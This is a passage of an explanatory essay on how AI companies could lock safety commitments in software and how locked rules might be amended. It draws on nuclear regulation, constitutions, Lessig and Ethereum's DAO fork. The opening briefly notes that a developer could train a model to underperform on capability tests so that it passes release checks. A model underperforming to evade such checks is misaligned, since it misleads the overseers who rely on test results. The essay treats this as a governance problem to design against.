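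The last difficulty would remain even if every chip had the mechanism, because hardware can count operations but safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. Chips could run a standard test during training and stop if the score was too high, but a developer could train its model to underperform on the test. Petrie and colleagues call designing tests that resist this a very difficult open problem. Some rules also depend on facts that no chip can observe, such as whether a user searching software for security flaws wants to repair them or exploit them. The model does much the same computation in either case.

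OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk would therefore still depend on a signed human decision. If the chips required outside signatures, OpenAI's leaders could no longer approve the model on their own. But the outsiders would need enough access to the model and enough expertise to understand what they were signing.

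## Deciding which commitments to lock and how they may be amended

If outsiders had to sign every change to a safety framework, they would spend most of their time on trivial changes and might block useful corrections. An AI company, or a legislator regulating it, therefore has to choose which commitments to lock so that the company can't change them alone. The choice depends on whether anyone can measure compliance with a commitment, how much damage an error would do, how fast the science moves, and who could enforce the commitment.

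The table applies these considerations to five common kinds of clause. Its entries are judgements that a reader may dispute.

| Clause | Measurable? | Cost of an error | Pace of the science | Possible enforcer | What to lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical release limit | Yes, once someone fixes the test settings | Dangerous release, or a safe model delayed | Fast | Release software, with outside signatures for changes | The duty to pass a limit; review the number yearly |
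| Security of model weights | Partly | Very high, because nobody can recall a stolen copy | Medium | Independent auditor or regulator | Which thieves the company must keep out |
| Outside testing | Yes, by a signed report on the exact model | Delay, or a missed danger | Slow for the duty, fast for the methods | Release software that requires the tester's signature | The duty and the tester's access |
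| Publication of results | Yes, by date and file | Usually low, but high if the report helps an attacker | Slow | Regulator | The deadline and an outside check on redactions |
| Judgement that risk is acceptable | No | Very high | Fast | Board, regulator or outside panel | Who decides and what evidence they must see |

Commitments to outside testing and publication are the best candidates for a firm lock. They are easy to check, and the reasons for them still apply when a new model appears. Developers have also dropped such commitments without telling readers, as OpenAI did with its 2023 commitment to independent audits.

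A numerical limit is easier to put into code but riskier to lock, because developers revise tests such as MASK. A company could lock the requirement that every model pass a published limit, and have the test and the number reviewed each year. The old number should stay in force until outsiders approve a new one. Otherwise, the company could escape the limit by missing the review.

For weight security, it makes sense to lock the result and leave the methods open, because a rule that named one encryption method could stop the company from replacing it after somebody broke it. The judgement that risk is acceptable has no such result, so a lock can cover only who makes the judgement and what evidence they must see.

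### What a bad lock costs

The argument for keeping written frameworks flexible applies even more strongly to code. A manager who learns that a test is faulty can ignore its result, but software will keep applying the test. McCann also acknowledges this limitation.

A threshold can also weaken without anyone editing it. Suppose the law requires a licence for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year (an invented rate). After three years, a model that once needed just over 10²⁶ operations needs only about 1.25 × 10²⁵, so a developer can train it without a licence. If the rule is as hard to tighten as to loosen, the lock makes it hard to lower the outdated threshold.

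The worst case is a rule that blocks an emergency repair. In a proposal from the early 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) noted that its regulations never allowed nuclear plants to depart from a licence condition, although emergencies could arise. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (1982) records a 5–0 vote that July to publish a proposed exception. The exception now in the Code of Federal Regulations lets a plant's operator depart from its licence in an emergency when public safety immediately requires it.

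### Constitutions and Lessig's warning

People who write constitutions face the same risk of making rules too easy or too hard to change. In the United States, three-quarters of the states must ratify an amendment, so 13 of the 50 can block one. This stops a temporary majority from abolishing free speech, but it also protected Prohibition, which the states ratified in 1919 and didn't repeal until 1933.

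The US Constitution protects each state's equal vote in the Senate even more strongly: no state can lose it without its own consent, so the party that stands to lose has a veto. People who might die in an AI catastrophe can't sign amendments to a release rule, so someone has to act for them. A regulator is the most natural choice, since it at least answers to a government they can vote out.

A constitution also owes some of its authority to public debate, which rules in software usually lack. The law professor Lawrence Lessig made this argument in a 2000 essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, where he also argued that the architecture of the internet regulates people much as law does. For example, engineers can build an age check that confirms only that a visitor is an adult, or one that also reveals the visitor's name and address. The design determines how much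 privacy the visitor keeps, whatever the law says.

People write the code, so people always make such choices. Lessig's concern was whether the public would have a role in them or "allow the coders to select our values for us". The same concern applies to a release check, since an engineer who decides to test a model only with reasoning on may have decided whether the public gets it. If outsiders then lock that setting without public discussion, they make an unaccountable choice harder to correct.

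As a partial remedy, Lessig proposed in *The Code Is the Law* (1999) that companies with closed code could publish the rules it enforces, "so the regulated can choose". This works for customers who can pick another product, but does less for bystanders, who can't opt out of a catastrophe and need a chance to object before the rule changes. A company can publish the limit, the settings and the exemptions even if it keeps some test questions secret.

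Lessig also warned against assuming that code is fixed. Sixteen years later, Ethereum's users showed that a community could revise code its makers had advertised as unstoppable.

### How Ethereum reversed The DAO theft

Ethereum is a network of computers that keeps a shared ledger of a currency called ether and runs programs called smart contracts. In 2016, thousands of people put ether worth about $250 million into The DAO, an investment fund governed by a smart contract. *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance* (DuPont, 2017) describes what happened next.

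Researchers called for a moratorium in May. One of them recalls in Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) that a colleague had warned about this type of contract as early as August 2014. The flawed contract worked like a cash machine that pays out before it updates the customer's balance, so a thief could withdraw the same money repeatedly.

On 13 June, the company that designed The DAO announced an update. Investors had to approve it in a vote, after a proposed two-week review, and then the miners (the operators of Ethereum's computers) had to adopt it. Four days after the announcement, an attacker began stealing from the fund and took about 3.7 million ether, or 30% of the total. A faster procedure might not have prevented the theft, because people had searched the code for the known flaw and found nothing.

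A second delay helped the victims. Anyone who left The DAO had to wait before spending their share, so the attacker couldn't cash out the stolen ether, and the community had about a month to respond. Both delays were meant to protect investors, but a company locking its safety rules needs the kind that slowed withdrawals and should avoid the kind that slowed repairs.

The Ethereum community first planned to block transactions involving the stolen funds. Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016) found that this would open the network to attacks that could overload it. The alternative was a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's rules that splits the ledger in two unless everyone adopts it.

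In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) set out the details of the fork for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network. At a chosen point in the ledger, new software would move all the ether in a list of accounts linked to The DAO into a recovery contract. Investors could then claim one ether for every 100 of their DAO tokens. The software only moved balances and left unrelated transactions alone, although some reports describe this as rolling back the ledger. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that the fork took place on 20 July and moved about 12 million ether.

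Who made the decision is less clear. Wilcke wrote that neither the foundation nor any other single entity could make it, but the foundation chose the default setting in its own software, using a poll in which people voted with their ether. Wilcke announced this only five days before the fork. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) reports that more than 85% of the votes favoured the fork, and Buterin reported that roughly 85% of miners joined it.

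*The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes an emergency intervention by a fairly small group of influential people, which miners, exchanges and users then ratified by adopting it. This description seems accurate, because participants could refuse the change but few had any influence over the options or the timetable.

A minority refused and kept running the original ledger as Ethereum Classic. Their declaration of independence (Ethereum Classic, 2016) called the poll unrepresentative and the fork rushed, and insisted that "code is law". But it allowed changes that fixed bugs in the underlying system, and only encouraged people not to change its principles by decree. The minority lost no coins by dissenting, because everyone who had held ether before the fork now had coins on both ledgers, as Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the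 Hard Fork*.

The fork shows that a lock in software lasts only as long as enough people keep running that software. But an AI company runs its own servers, so there are no independent miners who can refuse its update. An employee who objects to a weaker release rule can resign but can't keep the old rule in force.

The fork also worked because the stolen ether had never left the ledger, whereas nobody could recover a stolen model by editing a record. Two versions of a currency can coexist, but a group that kept running a dangerous model could harm people who had rejected it. A key shared among outsiders fits an AI company's situation more closely, provided the outsiders are independent and the company can't bypass the check.

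### A procedure for changing locked rules

US nuclear regulation treats changes that reduce a commitment differently from changes that don't. *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a plant's operator revise its quality assurance programme without prior approval if the revision does not "reduce the commitments" in it. To reduce them, the operator must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission every affected page, the reason for the change and the basis for believing that the programme still meets the required standards.

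If the NRC doesn't reply within 60 days, the reduction counts as accepted. That would be a poor default for a limit on dangerous models, since an overworked regulator could approve a weaker limit by falling behind. The NRC's rule for emergency plans is a better example. An operator that wants to make its plan less effective must first get a licence amendment approved.

Even the word "reduce" needs a definition. In 1995 an industry group asked the NRC to let nuclear plants make a wider range of changes without approval. The NRC responded in 1999 by listing six kinds of change that don't count as reductions, such as replacing specific job titles with generic ones and adopting a newer quality standard that the NRC has approved (NRC, 1999). An AI developer would need a similar list so that its outside signatories don't have to vote on minor changes such as renaming a committee.

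A procedure for AI developers could look like this. The periods and numbers of signatures are illustrative.

| Kind of change | Who must approve | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | Two company officers | Two days after publication |
| Weakening, or a mixture | Three of five outside keyholders | At least 60 days after publication |
| Emergency | Two company officers and one outside keyholder | Immediately, for at most 14 days |

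For every change, the company would publish a redline of the document and the code, and a list of which commitments become stronger or weaker. In an emergency, it would publish these within a day. If the outside keyholders didn't answer, the old rule would stay in force.

A company should be able to make an emergency change only when the change reduces an immediate danger, and a rival's launch wouldn't count as one. The software would restore the old rule after 14 days, and the company could extend the change only through the ordinary procedure. Stopping a model should never require anyone's approval.

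The amendment procedure must also apply to changes to the procedure itself. Otherwise, the company could cut the waiting period to one day and then weaken any commitment it liked.

Even if a company can get quick approval to tighten a rule, it may hesitate to do so when it can't easily loosen the rule again. It could instead announce the stricter rule as a six-month trial, after which the previous rule would return. The company would have to label the rule a trial from the start so that nobody mistook it for a permanent commitment.

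### Testing the procedure on a mixed change

Suppose a company has locked a rule that a model's dishonesty rate must be below 50% both with and without reasoning. On 1 March it proposes to lower the limit to 48% but test only with reasoning on. It could truthfully announce a stricter limit. Two sets of scores illustrate the effect of the change, the first from xAI's Grok 4 Fast and the second invented.

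| Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Old rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 63% | Refuse | Allow |
| 49% | 45% | Allow | Refuse |

A change counts as a strengthening only if the new rule allows nothing that the old one prohibited. The proposal fails this test because of the first row, so it needs outside consent. Zhu likewise codes a mixed change as a weakening.

With scores rounded to whole percentages, software can check all 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible pairs. The proposal would allow 2,448 pairs that are currently refused and refuse 100 that are currently allowed. Not all pairs are equally likely, but these counts would make it hard to present the change as mainly a tightening.

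The company can split the proposal. The 48% limit, applied to both settings, only strengthens the commitment, so it takes effect on 3 March. The plan to stop testing with reasoning off has to wait until at least 30 April. In the meantime, the keyholders ask for evidence, and the company replies that few customers turn reasoning off.

The keyholders could reasonably reject that argument, since a small share of a large customer base may still be many people. They might instead agree to drop the second test for any model that customers can't run with reasoning off. A model with Grok 4 Fast's scores could then go on sale with reasoning permanently on. The company would still have to publish this narrower version 60 days before it took effect.

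Now suppose that on 20 March the company finds a serious fault in the model it is selling. It wants to return to the previous model, but the release check blocks that model because it has no stored score. Two officers and one keyholder sign an exemption for that exact model. The exemption lasts until 3 April, which gives the company two weeks to run the missing test. If the older model fails, the company has to withdraw it when the exemption ends.

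A change to a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" would be harder to classify, because there are no scores to compare. The keyholders would have to decide whether the new wording allows anything that the old wording ruled out. If they can't tell, they should treat the change as a weakening, and the company can try to write a clearer sentence during the 60 days.
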